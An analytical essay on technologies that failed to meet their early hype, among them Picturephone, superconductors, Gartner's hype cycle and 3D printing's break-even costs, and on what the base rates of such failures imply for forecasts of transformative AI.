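# Technologies that failed to deliver their early hype, and what they imply for forecasts of transformative AI

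## What it means for a technology to fall short of its hype

Hype is the part of the public's expectations of a technology that exceeds what the evidence of the time supports. Airships, supersonic airliners and nuclear power all attracted it. In a book on hype and failure, reviewed by Rao in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil includes all three among the inventions that never lived up to their promise. All three worked, but none came to dominate its field as its supporters had hoped.

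Sceptics of artificial intelligence (AI) cite episodes like these as reasons to expect another disappointment. People who expect a great deal from AI can instead cite aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers, which, as Evans recalls in *Not even wrong*, all struck people as toys at first. Neither set of examples proves much until one knows what people had promised, by when, and what counts as falling short.

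### Claims with a size and a date

Because the definition of hype depends on evidence, a wild guess is hype even if it comes true, while a careful forecast can be wrong without being hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper about AI research, similarly counts as hype any claim about performance or capability that has neither empirical support nor rigorous theory behind it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) focuses on how hype unfolds, describing rising expectations and attention that are often followed by disappointment. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) distinguishes "semantic" hype, an exaggerated tone, from "discursive" hype, a large wave of media coverage. An exaggerated tone is probably the better warning sign, since some technologies deserve heavy coverage.

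According to the quantum paper, vague claims can contribute to both the tone and the coverage, because they easily become exaggerated and because a broad description interests more people than a narrow one. Vague claims also benefit whoever makes them, because nobody can show them to be wrong. Someone who says "this will change everything," for example, can always ask for more time or interpret "everything" more loosely.

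A promise can be checked when it specifies how much will change and by when. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives examples from old forecasting exercises. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which can be checked against the statistics. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 prediction was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, because the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s onward, this prediction comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Loose wording also makes it easy to adjust a prediction afterwards.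 Karpf, who reread the archive of the magazine *WIRED* for *The Curse of the Long Boom*, warns that people who reinterpret their old predictions until they look correct never learn anything from them.

The American telephone company AT&T made forecasts specific enough to check. When it launched an improved Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, in 1970, its officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year after the launch there, and that AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide in 1973.

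### Four things a promise can be about

Judging the size of a promise requires knowing what was promised. A promise can be about whether the device works, what it costs, how many people use it, or what it changes in the world. People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, usually from a smaller claim to a larger one. For example, they conclude that everyone will have the device because it works, and then that life will be different because everyone will have it.

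Picturephone worked, though not well. It sent a black-and-white picture of 250 lines, about half the number in ordinary television, to a screen about five inches square, with sound and image slightly out of sync. Its cost was a bigger problem. A three-minute call from a public booth in 1964 cost $16 to $27, and the 1970 model needed three pairs of wires where a voice call needed one, plus an amplifier every mile. Use stayed near zero, so the device did not replace face-to-face meetings as intended. The *Invention & Technology* article argues that most people never wanted to see the person at the other end. That explanation looks too strong today, because video calls became ordinary once they cost next to nothing and most people already owned a camera and a screen. Price and the lack of anyone else to call must have accounted for a good part of the failure.

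In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks gives rough durations for a similar set of stages. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption typically takes another twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of continuous use at scale. Brooks first heard a talk on a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he now rides in driverless taxis in San Francisco, though these are still a tiny fraction of the city's cars. The separation of the stages is persuasive, but the durations are weaker evidence because Brooks chose the examples himself, and those behind the fifty-year figure, such as electrification and container shipping, all eventually succeeded.

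Edgerton (2008), a historian of technology, complains that discussions of technology focus on invention and first use and neglect the things people actually use. Similarly, much hype starts from good evidence that a device works, but the expectation is about what the device will change.

### What "failed" can mean

Historians are wary of the phrase "failed technology". Gooday observes in *Re-writing the "book of blots"* that those who use it have not always made their assumptions clear. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, treats failure as ranging from machines that do not work at all to poor economics and late delivery. The phrase can refer to at least five outcomes.

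- The technology never worked. Hyperloop, which Elon Musk promoted, would have carried passengers in capsules through a tube with most of the air pumped out. Test runs aside, no company ever opened a line, and Brooks reports that every firm founded to commercialise it has closed.
- It worked for a smaller use. The inventor Dean Kamen said that the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeler, would transform cities; it turned out to be an expensive scooter, in the words of MIT Technology Review. 3D printing, which builds objects up layer by layer, belongs here too, with steady work in prototypes and specialised parts while mass production carried on.
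- It arrived late. California's air regulator ruled in 1990 that zero-emission vehicles had to make up 2% of the cars produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, as *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) records. With the last deadline approaching, California Air Resources Board's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* counted about 2,300 electric vehicles on the state's roads. The share of new cars was 29.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). A rule is a target and not a forecast, but Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) confirms that the technology also advanced more slowly than the regulators had expected.
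- It worked and somebody stopped it, or stopped making it. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's example, which Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all 'failed' technology as failure* (2012) passes on, is the gas refrigerator: it kept food cold perfectly well, and kitchens went electric anyway. Human spaceflight after Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, fits here as far as the Moon is concerned, because the rockets worked and the government ended the flights.
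- It worked but lacked the property that people claimed for it. Lumosity sold computer games as a defence against mental decline. The games ran, but the US Federal Trade Commission said that the company "did not have the science to back up its ads", as MIT Technology Review's *The Biggest Technology Failures of 2016* reports. Bitcoin is a candidate for this group: the digital currency changes hands as designed, while its supposed power to protect savings against inflation is a separate claim that needs separate evidence.

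The outcomes can overlap, and the verdict also depends on whether a single product or a whole class of products is being judged. MIT Technology Review calls Google Glass, Google's computerised glasses, "a failed product, not a failed technology", because other firms' display glasses were selling. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* uses Picturephone to illustrate the general point that any single product is more likely to fail than its class, because the class fails only if every product in it does. Suppose five companies each sell a video telephone and each has an 80% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the outcome for all five depends on one shared obstacle, such as the price of bandwidth, that chance rises towards 80%. The failure of one product is therefore weak evidence that its class will fail, unless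 the cause would also make the other products fail.

### The date of the verdict

In 1985 the *New York Times* columnist Erik Sandberg-Diment predicted that "the real future of the laptop computer will remain in the specialized niche markets", in a passage reprinted in Nextgov's *Choice Quotes from a 1985 New York Times Story* (2016). He granted that screens would improve, prices would fall and many laptops would probably sell, but he could not imagine the average user taking one along on a fishing trip. His view fairly described the laptops of 1985.

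Three years later the Los Angeles Times' *LIFTOFF FOR LAPTOPS* reported soaring sales. An analyst told the paper that until very recently a buyer had to need portability badly "to put up with those crummy machines". A manager at the accounting firm Deloitte Haskins & Sells had waited for the technology to catch up with its promise and now expected to buy up to 90 laptops within six months, though the best-equipped models cost as much as $11,000. A list of disappointing technologies drawn up in 1986 could reasonably have included the laptop. Sandberg-Diment had foreseen better and cheaper machines, but not that people would change their minds about what a portable computer was for once they had a decent one.

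The article that makes fun of Picturephone also dismisses video calls over the internet as "a niche product at best". That was a fair description when the article was written, but a premature verdict on the technology.

Waiting longer cannot fully settle the question, though, because someone willing to wait indefinitely would never call any technology a failure. A researcher whom CNRS News interviewed about abandoned innovations asked how long a failure takes to become a success, and whether it can then fail again. One solution is to judge a promise by the date it set. AT&T's claim about 1980 is still false even though video calling later became common, because the claim that it would one day be common is a different one, which turned out to be true. California's electric cars had plainly missed their target in 2003, yet by 2025 one in four new cars sold worldwide was electric, according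 to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, thinks it is typical for forecasters to see correctly what will come but get the timing wrong. Whether a delay of that length counts as failure depends on who is judging, since it can ruin an investor but may hardly matter to someone planning a city for the next century.

### Transformative AI, reference classes and base rates

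Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it in roughly those words and adds a more detailed test. AI passes if it can do, unaided, all the work human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition on that scale. It also passes if it can perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016, for about what human workers would cost. A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, qualifies if it becomes the main driver of the transition.

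The short definition is a promise about what AI changes, while the detailed one, the jobs test, is a promise about whether AI works and what it costs. Karnofsky says that neither strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one too. That "quite likely" matters because it involves the same inference AT&T got wrong, from whether a technology works and what it costs to what it changes.

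Readers tend to picture too small a change when they think of transformative AI. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, plotted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that nobody has made clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years of 2016 therefore gives a date and a probability for a rather vaguely defined event.

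One way to judge a forecast is to look at how similar ones turned out. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Suppose newspapers in some year predicted that 40 devices would be in most homes within twenty years, and 6 of them were. The base rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. A forecaster judging the same prediction about a new device would start at 15% and then move up or down for whatever is special about that device. Muehlhauser notes that an available base rate is often the best place to start.

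The 15% success rate is less reliable than it looks. If 10 of the 40 devices were already getting cheaper fast when the newspapers wrote about them, and 5 of the 6 successes came from those 10, then the initial estimate for a new device that is also getting cheaper fast should be 50%. The time allowed for success matters just as much. If it is forty years instead of twenty, perhaps 14 of the 40 devices succeeded, which is 35%.

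### Why lists of flops give no failure rate

The many articles and books about famous flops cannot show how often hyped technologies fail, because they cover cases chosen because they failed and leave out the total number of hyped technologies. A list of ten flops would mean a failure rate of 83% if twelve technologies had been hyped, but 2% if five hundred had been.

Memory probably makes lists of hyped technologies even less representative. They tend to include spectacular flops with famous inventors and omit dull ones that quietly ran out of money. They also omit technologies that succeeded, because few people remember how extravagant the early claims about them sounded, leaving no successes to compare with the failures.

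Lists of successes have the same defect in reverse. Evans cites aircraft and telephones, which looked like toys at first and became widely used, but leaves out the inventions that never became more than toys. Academic history has also favoured successful technologies, as Coopersmith points out, and a paper in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a history of science congress, warns that studying only successes makes technical change look like a straight and rational path. Muehlhauser found the same selectivity in arguments about forecasting, where one side collects old predictions that look prescient and the other collects embarrassing ones.

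Usefully estimating how often technologies fall short of their hype requires a list made before the outcomes were known. MIT Technology Review has named ten "breakthrough" technologies nearly every year since 2001, and Duarte and Zhang (2025) reviewed about 240 of them in *techno-optimism and the flop*. They find clear flops, such as phones with 3D interfaces (named in 2010) and the instant healing of wounds with nanotechnology (2007). Other cases are harder to call flops. Brain-machine interfaces, from the 2001 list, may only be dormant. Natural language processing, from the same year, became a foundation for later breakthroughs. Project Loon, Google's plan to bring internet access to remote places by balloon, closed in 2021, but the satellite service Starlink now serves the same purpose.

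Duarte and Zhang offer these as examples and do not count the flops. A count would describe only the technologies that one magazine's experts admired, which may do better or worse than hyped technologies in general. Someone would also have to decide afterwards what each entry had promised, because the only question the magazine asked consistently was whether a technology could "change our lives", without specifying how much or by when.

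## Why expectations run ahead, and how often hyped technologies recover

A technology gets onto a list of breakthroughs only after many people have made claims for it, and those claims tend to grow as they pass from one group to the next, even if nobody lies. Engineers, investors, officials and journalists can each add a little to the claims, for reasons that make sense in their jobs, and together produce a bigger promise than any of them would have made alone.

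### How a promise grows

Sociologists have studied this process since the 1990s in a field called the "sociology of expectations". Its central idea is that a statement about a technology's future can help bring that future about by attracting money and people (Borup et al., 2006, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*).

High expectations usually begin with a prototype, which shows that something is possible under conditions its builders chose, often at a cost no customer would pay. Predicting that it will become a product requires an assumption about the remaining problems, and it is easy to assume they are routine. Borup and colleagues point out that people close to the research are often less certain about it than people further away. That makes sense, since the builders know which shortcuts they took.

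Builders also have to compete for money. Suppose ten groups apply for one grant, and their honest estimates of the time to a working product range from 5 to 25 years, with an average of 15. If the funder wants quick results, the group that said 5 years wins, and the public hears that figure. But if the groups' errors were random, the average was the better guess, and the public now expects the product ten years earlier than it should.

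Funders in turn have to defend their choice of technology to ministers, boards or shareholders. Few of these people can judge the technology itself, so funders justify it with a story about jobs, a disease or a foreign rival. They end up making promises about what the technology will change rather than what it does. This also makes it harder for them to back out, because their own reputations now depend on those promises.

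Finally, a promise becomes a target once enough people accept it. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described this in 1993 as a "promise-requirement cycle", in which researchers receive money and freedom to pursue the promise and have to deliver it in return. Their partial results then support new promises. Competitors join because they fear falling behind.

Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted from a few years of data that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip companies eventually wrote the expected pace into a shared road map, and a company that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it. The prediction held for decades, partly because so many people worked to meet it. A target attracts effort, but that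 effort still has to overcome physical limits and costs. California's regulators also turned a promise into a target when they set quotas for electric cars in 1990, but the quotas were not met.

High-temperature superconductivity went through all of these steps in about a year and a half. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examines its hype alongside that of internet telephony and gene therapy. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold, and until 1986 the best materials had to stay within about 23 degrees of absolute zero. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two physicists at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, reported a ceramic that seemed to work at around 30 degrees above absolute zero. Early in 1987 other researchers found a related ceramic that worked at 93 degrees above, warm enough to be cooled with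 liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than liquid helium.

Small laboratory samples of the new ceramic superconductors led people to expect power lines that lose no energy and trains that float above their tracks. In July 1987 President Reagan addressed a federal conference on the commercial uses of superconductors and announced an eleven-point plan to speed up their commercial use, and Japan soon had a research consortium. But the new materials were brittle, like other ceramics, and turning them into long wires that carried useful currents took decades. Most hospital MRI scanners still use the older metal superconductors in their magnets. The ceramics have found a use in experimental magnets for fusion reactors.

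Van Lente and his co-authors compared three cases and found that the shape of the hype varied a lot. They attribute this partly to people holding expectations at several levels. An investor can give up on one company's wire and still believe in superconductors, or give up on superconductors and still believe that the world needs better power lines. A field seems to cope better with a disappointment at one level if expectations at the other levels hold. This is a reason to doubt that all hyped technologies rise and fall along the same curve.

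### Gartner's curve

The most famous claim that hyped technologies recover comes from Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on technology. In 1992 Howard Fosdick published an article in a small trade magazine, *Enterprise Systems Journal*, with a graph in which publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. According to Gerard, a system administrator and critic of Bitcoin who traced this history, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the graph for a 1995 report, and Gartner used it heavily once it saw how much people liked the story. Fosdick had not assumed that every technology would recover, and wanted to help readers tell which ones had a future.

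Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

- *Innovation trigger.* A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
- *Peak of inflated expectations.* More people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it can do what they need.
- *Trough of disillusionment.* The excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
- *Slope of enlightenment.* Early adopters see the first benefits, and others begin to understand how to adapt the technology.
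- *Plateau of productivity.* More users get real benefits, and the technology goes mainstream.

The chart's vertical axis shows expectations and its horizontal axis shows time. Gartner says a technology usually takes three to five years to move across the whole chart, and that some drop out before the end.

Gartner offers clients what it calls an objective map, meant to keep them from adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late or keeping it too long. A rough sense of timing can be of some use to a buyer even without knowing how many technologies fail. But Gartner also tells clients that the method gives them a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", and that claim needs the same kind of evidence as any other forecast.

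Gartner reviewed more than 2,000 technologies in 2016 to choose those for its main chart, Analytics India Magazine reported. Its analysts place each one on the curve using research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients, then add a symbol for the number of years they think it needs to reach the plateau. The two judgements are separate, so two technologies can sit side by side in the trough even if analysts expect one to reach the plateau in two years and the other in more than ten.

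The hype cycle rests on the analysts' judgement. *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), a post on the cartoonist's blog Marketoonist, calls the method more subjective than scientific and quotes Fenn describing the curve as "an observation we were seeing with technology". In her account, a technology recovers from the backlash when somebody, "often Apple", gets the product right, and then everyone buys it. That fits smartphones well, but it is less obvious who would do this for a technology that consumers never see.

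Readers of Gerard's article noticed that Fosdick's graph had a separate line for how effective the technology really was, while Gartner's has only one line. That line follows talk as it rises to the peak, but appears to follow use as it rises to the plateau. If so, the second rise doesn't show talk recovering, and the analyst has to switch measures somewhere in the trough. After the switch, there would be nothing to plot for a technology that nobody ends up using.

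### Following technologies from one chart to the next

Gartner has published its chart for emerging technologies every year since 1995, so anyone can compare a technology's position in a given year with what later became of it. Hardly anyone seems to have done so in the first two decades. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, writes in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) that he looked for such a retrospective, found nothing useful and decided to write one.

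Even the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, went on to have very different histories. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly finished in 1995 but took decades to mature, which is hard to reconcile with a timeline of three to five years.

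For his main review, Mullany followed technologies from year to year across all seventeen charts from 2000 to 2016. He came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). Some technologies came and went quickly, while others stayed on the charts without getting any closer. Quantum computing was more than a decade away on the 2000 chart, and Mullany thought it probably still was in 2016. His other main example of a technology that keeps receding into the future, in a lesson reprinted in Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017), is the brain-computer interface, which lets people control machines by thought. Both technologies were still on the way when he wrote, so they hadn't failed, but they weren't following the Hype Cycle's curve either.

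Technologies can also turn up late on Gartner's charts. Gerard's example is the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been at the peak on any earlier chart. Smartphones may never have had a hype phase, but it is at least as likely that Gartner's analysts listed them under another heading or missed them.

Mullany thinks people believe in the curve partly because they remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, and partly because they remember the technologies that survived and forget the ones that vanished. The second bias also makes lists of successes misleading.

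Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reached a similar view in *The hype cycle model*. They looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found incongruences, such as technologies that appear suddenly on the plateau with no earlier history on the charts. They suggest that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but as patterns that a technology may or may not go through, and fit them into existing models of how technologies develop. This seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than Gartner's curve, because it allows for a technology with a peak and nothing after it.

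### The Economist's count

Neither review reports how often hyped technologies recover after falling out of favour. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published in August 2024, extends Mullany's work with Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

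Some technologies do follow the curve, according to the article. Investors in nineteenth-century Britain, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, bought railway shares until the bubble burst, and the railway companies then used the capital they had raised to lay track across the country. Similarly, the internet crash of 2000 brought down 135 big online companies, but telecoms firms had already spent billions on the fibre-optic cables that today's internet runs on. Both technologies recovered because the boom had paid for something durable that other people could use after the bust. There is less reason to expect a revival when a boom leaves nothing like this behind. The article lists carbon nanotubes, Web3 (a proposed internet built on the same technology as Bitcoin) and the idea of a 3D printer in every home as booms that had not come back.

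The one-fifth figure counts only technologies that boomed, crashed and then recovered. Treating it as the chance that a hyped technology succeeds would count those that succeeded without a crash as failures. Cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet, went from nothing to widespread use in a fairly straight line, and so did social media. Solar power seems to be doing the same.

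The two estimates together allow a rough calculation of what the success rate could be. Take 100 technologies. If 20 completed the cycle, and those 20 are the four in ten that climbed out of the trough, then about 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 of them stayed there. The other 50 never had a trough. Some spread smoothly and some fizzled out before anyone had the time to become disillusioned, and the article does not give the proportions. So the share of all 100 that ended up in widespread use could be as low as 20%, if none of the other 50 made it, or as high as 70%, if all of them did. (This assumes that every technology that left the trough went on to widespread use. If some stalled halfway, more than 50 must have fallen in, and the upper limit drops.)

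For a technology already in the trough, the relevant figure is the 40% that recover. With that many recoveries, the trough doesn't prove that a technology is finished. But the rate would have to be close to 100% for the trough to be merely a stage on the way to success, which is how supporters of a fallen technology like to present it. Gerard complains that promoters of Bitcoin do this whenever the price is down.

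AI's history shows that whether a hyped technology seems to have recovered depends on when one checks. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* recalls the excitement of the 1960s over ELIZA, an early chatbot, and the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and funding fell away. Research interest was still declining in 2020, before generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, revived it. A count made in 1995 would have put AI among the technologies that boomed and did not come back. The article presents this history as evidence against the curve, since AI had gone through hype and despair more than once without reaching the plateau. It is also evidence that a technology that has not recovered may still do so.

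### What the counts leave out

The article does not give the number of technologies behind these estimates or the rule for deciding which had recovered. If 50 technologies had fallen into the trough, sampling error alone would give the "six in ten" a range of roughly 46% to 74%. Disagreement about what counts as a recovery would add to that uncertainty. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively with "vibe-based data". "Maybe a fifth" and "six in ten" are probably about as precise as the data allow.

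Including technologies that only recently entered the trough can also understate the recovery rate. Suppose 10 of the 50 entered during the last two years of the count. They have hardly had time to recover, yet they are counted as technologies that did not. If all 20 recoveries came from the other 40, the recovery rate among technologies that had enough time is 50%, compared with 40% for the whole group.

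Gartner chose the technologies for clients who buy technology for companies, so the counts are better evidence about business computing than about aircraft or medicines. This selection may bias the results in either direction. Analysts who pick technologies that clients already ask about will include many fads, which makes failures look more common. But they may also leave out inventions that failed before any client had heard of them, which makes failures look rarer.

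Technologies also appear on the charts under different names. Brain-computer interfaces, for example, also appeared under "human augmentation". Someone who follows the names will mistake a change of label for one technology vanishing and another arriving. A technology can also leave the emerging technologies chart either because everyone has lost interest in it or because it is no longer emerging. Gartner publishes more than 130 different hype cycles, so an entry that drops out of one may be doing well on another. Someone counting recoveries can't tell whether a technology that left the charts succeeded or failed without looking up what happened to it elsewhere.

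Gartner now allows for some failure. Its 2018 guide to the curve, which Gerard quotes, includes the label "obsolete before plateau" for technologies that will fail in the market or be overtaken by a competing solution. The label makes the charts more accurate, but it also makes the curve harder to test. *Gartner's Hype Cycle as myth* (2021) observes that the time axis has no fixed units, so equal distances along it can stand for very different numbers of years. If a technology can take any length of time to reach the plateau, or never reach it, almost no history would contradict the curve.

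The same essay raises the possibility that the chart changes what it describes. Investors who see a technology heading for the trough may hold back their money, which deepens the trough. Some of the six in ten might therefore have recovered if Gartner had never drawn one. This would be van Lente's cycle in reverse, with people expecting disappointment and helping to cause it by acting on that expectation. A review of research on the curve by Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) describes its influence on investors' decisions as prominent, so the worry is reasonable, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

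### Where Gartner puts AI

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney had become very popular, according to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a blog post by the software company Pragmatic Coders. Gartner said at the time that the excitement rested on hand-picked examples. By the 2025 chart, generative AI had reached the trough of disillusionment (BigDATAwire, 2025). AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were at the peak on that chart.

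Gartner defines the trough by early adopters' reports of poor performance and low returns, so a technology can be in it while still improving quickly. According to BigDATAwire, Gartner placed generative AI there because companies had found that a model alone does not produce value, and many teams lacked the skills or rules to manage one. Fewer than half had formal policies to track who was using generative AI and who was accountable for it. These adoption problems would slow down even a very good technology.

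Alongside each hype cycle chart, Gartner's analysts publish a table of how much benefit they expect from every entry. In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), they call that year's table unusual because so many entries were rated "transformational" or "high", while only one was rated low and none moderate. Although Gartner sells the hype cycle as a guide to seeing through hype, its analysts expected large benefits from nearly every entry. They may be right, but the ratings show that Gartner does not intend the trough as a verdict against AI.

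Gartner's public summary of its 2026 chart, published on 1 October, describes the market but does not place generative AI or agents on the curve (Gartner, 2026). Gartner's concerns about generative AI have moved from what the models can do to whether applications built on them are reliable and pay for themselves. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, but more than 60% expect to do so within two years. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control.

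Gartner's forecast of cancellations could prove right even if agents are widely adopted. A company that starts five agent projects and cancels two still has three, and if most organisations did the same, agents would be in use almost everywhere. The 60% figure deserves more suspicion because it records what organisations expect to do, and fewer than a third as many have done it. It therefore measures the same expectations that Gartner's curve describes.

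## Why 3D printing did not replace mass production

The Economist's list of booms that had not come back by 2024 included the idea of a 3D printer in every home. Its 2011 briefing *The printed world* had already called home printing "probably a faraway dream", though it expected printers to transform factories. Home printing and factory printing ran into different obstacles, so the two hopes need separate explanations.

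### What people expected

Bre Pettis, the head of the printer company MakerBot, made one of the boldest promises to households when he launched a $2,200 desktop printer in London in 2012. He said in Dezeen's *3D printing is "bringing the factory back to the individual"* that people had worked at home before the industrial revolution, and that cheap printers would let them do so again. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *WIRED*, made a fuller case the same year in his book *Makers*, arguing that desktop machines would open manufacturing to amateurs, as the personal computer and the web had opened publishing.

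In *The third industrial revolution* (2012), The Economist suggested that printers might in time make "almost anything, anywhere", including in a garage or an African village. An engineer in the desert who lacked a tool would download the design and print it. Some people expected printing to decentralise manufacturing completely and even reverse the growth of cities. The trade blog Fabbaloo reported this view in *The Economist on 3D Printing* (2011). It was keen on printers but doubted that they would reverse the growth of cities, because cities have other advantages.

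If people can print things where they need them, they should have less reason to ship them. The delivery company DHL put this possibility on a conference agenda in 2010. The Dutch bank ING gave the highest estimate in 2017, that as much as 40% of world trade could disappear by 2040 (cited in Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019, *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, World Bank).

Few claims from the boom years came with a date, but The Economist's 2011 briefing contained two that did. Terry Wohlers, who runs a research firm on the industry, said that over 20% of printers' output was final products rather than prototypes, and predicted that the share would reach 50% by 2020. That could happen without affecting mass production, because it is a share of what printers make, not of what factories make. Neil Hopkinson of Loughborough University made the more relevant forecast. He said his team's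 printing process could already compete with injection moulding in runs of about 1,000 items, and within five years would compete in runs of tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands.

### How a printer builds an object

Software cuts a digital design into thin slices, and the printer makes them one on top of another. Some machines lay down a thread of molten plastic. Others spread powder on a tray and solidify the slice's pattern with a laser, an electron beam or liquid binder, then lower the tray by a fraction of a millimetre and spread the next layer. The aerospace group EADS printed titanium parts in layers 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres thick.

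A 3D printer laying down layers 25 microns thick needs 2,000 of them to make a part five centimetres tall. Thicker layers save time but leave coarser steps on curved and sloping surfaces. Larger parts take even longer, because a part twice as large in every direction contains eight times as much material. An injection-moulding machine forces molten plastic into a metal cavity and can finish a small part in well under a minute.

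Many plastic prints also tend to split along their layers, because the bond between layers is weaker than the plastic itself. Engineers had fewer materials to choose from as well. Machine Design's *When to go Direct Digital Manufacturing* warns that the properties of a printed material might not exactly match those of the resin or alloy it replaces.

### The break-even calculation

A February 2011 Economist article, excerpted in Harvard University's *Economist article*, claimed that 3D printing makes single items as cheaply as thousands and therefore undermines economies of scale. The claim about single items is roughly true, but economies of scale still matter because moulded parts get cheaper as volume rises, while printed parts cost about the same at any volume.

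A manufacturer that moulds a part pays T once for the tooling, mainly the mould, and then a small amount m for each copy, so n copies cost T/n + m each. A printed part costs about p whatever the volume. Moulding is therefore cheaper when n is greater than T/(p − m).

If, for example, tooling costs $20,000, each moulded copy costs $0.50 and each printed copy costs $5, moulding becomes cheaper than printing above about 4,400 parts (20,000/4.50).

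| Parts made | Cost of each moulded part | Cost of each printed part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200.50 | $5 |
| 1,000 | $20.50 | $5 |
| 10,000 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 100,000 | $0.70 | $5 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.52 | $5 |

3D printing is forty times cheaper than moulding for a run of a hundred parts, but moulding is almost ten times cheaper for a run of a million, saving about $4.5 million.

Published break-even volumes are of the same general size, though they vary a lot. Hopkinson and Dickens (2003), in *Analysis of rapid manufacturing*, compared injection moulding with three kinds of printing and found that printing was cheaper for some shapes, even for parts made in the thousands. In an example from MoldMaking Technology's *When to Shift*, moulding becomes cheaper after only 146 assemblies. For a run of 50, each assembly costs $4,500 if moulded and $1,544 if printed. The break-even volume is low despite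 an implied tooling cost of roughly $225,000 because the job required an expensive flame-retardant material, which made each printed assembly expensive.

More expensive moulds raise the break-even volume. Machine Design puts the price of a single mould at $75,000 or more and the wait at 8 to 16 weeks. In the illustrative case, a $75,000 mould would raise the break-even volume to about 16,700 parts.

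Cheaper printing also raises the break-even volume, slowly at first. Halving the cost of a printed copy to $2.50 puts the volume at 10,000 copies, and cutting the cost to $1 puts it at 40,000. For printing to be cheaper on a run of a million, the cost per copy would have to fall from $5 to below 52 cents, close to the cost of a moulded copy excluding the mould.

Hopkinson had some reason for optimism, since he estimated that his process could make a plastic snowboard buckle for 16 cents. In 2017 HP advertised a break-even volume of up to 110,000 parts, though it sells fast powder-based printers and so had an interest in a high number. Hopkinson's forecast may therefore have come true, a little late, for small parts that suit the process. But many everyday plastic goods still sell in the millions, well above HP's figure.

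The formula leaves out some advantages of printing. A company can change the design without paying for another mould, and it can print a spare part on request instead of storing it for years. The formula also leaves out the cost of cleaning and finishing printed parts, and it assumes the printer is never idle. These factors can shift the break-even volume for a particular product, but they would rarely close a tenfold gap in cost. The 2011 briefing itself said that established methods were "unlikely to be swept away" and that printers would be used alongside them.

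### Why home printing stalled

A household chooses between printing a product and buying it from a shop, where the price already spreads the cost of the mould over everyone who buys the product. So although a household seldom needs 4,400 of anything, the same arithmetic does not favour printing at home.

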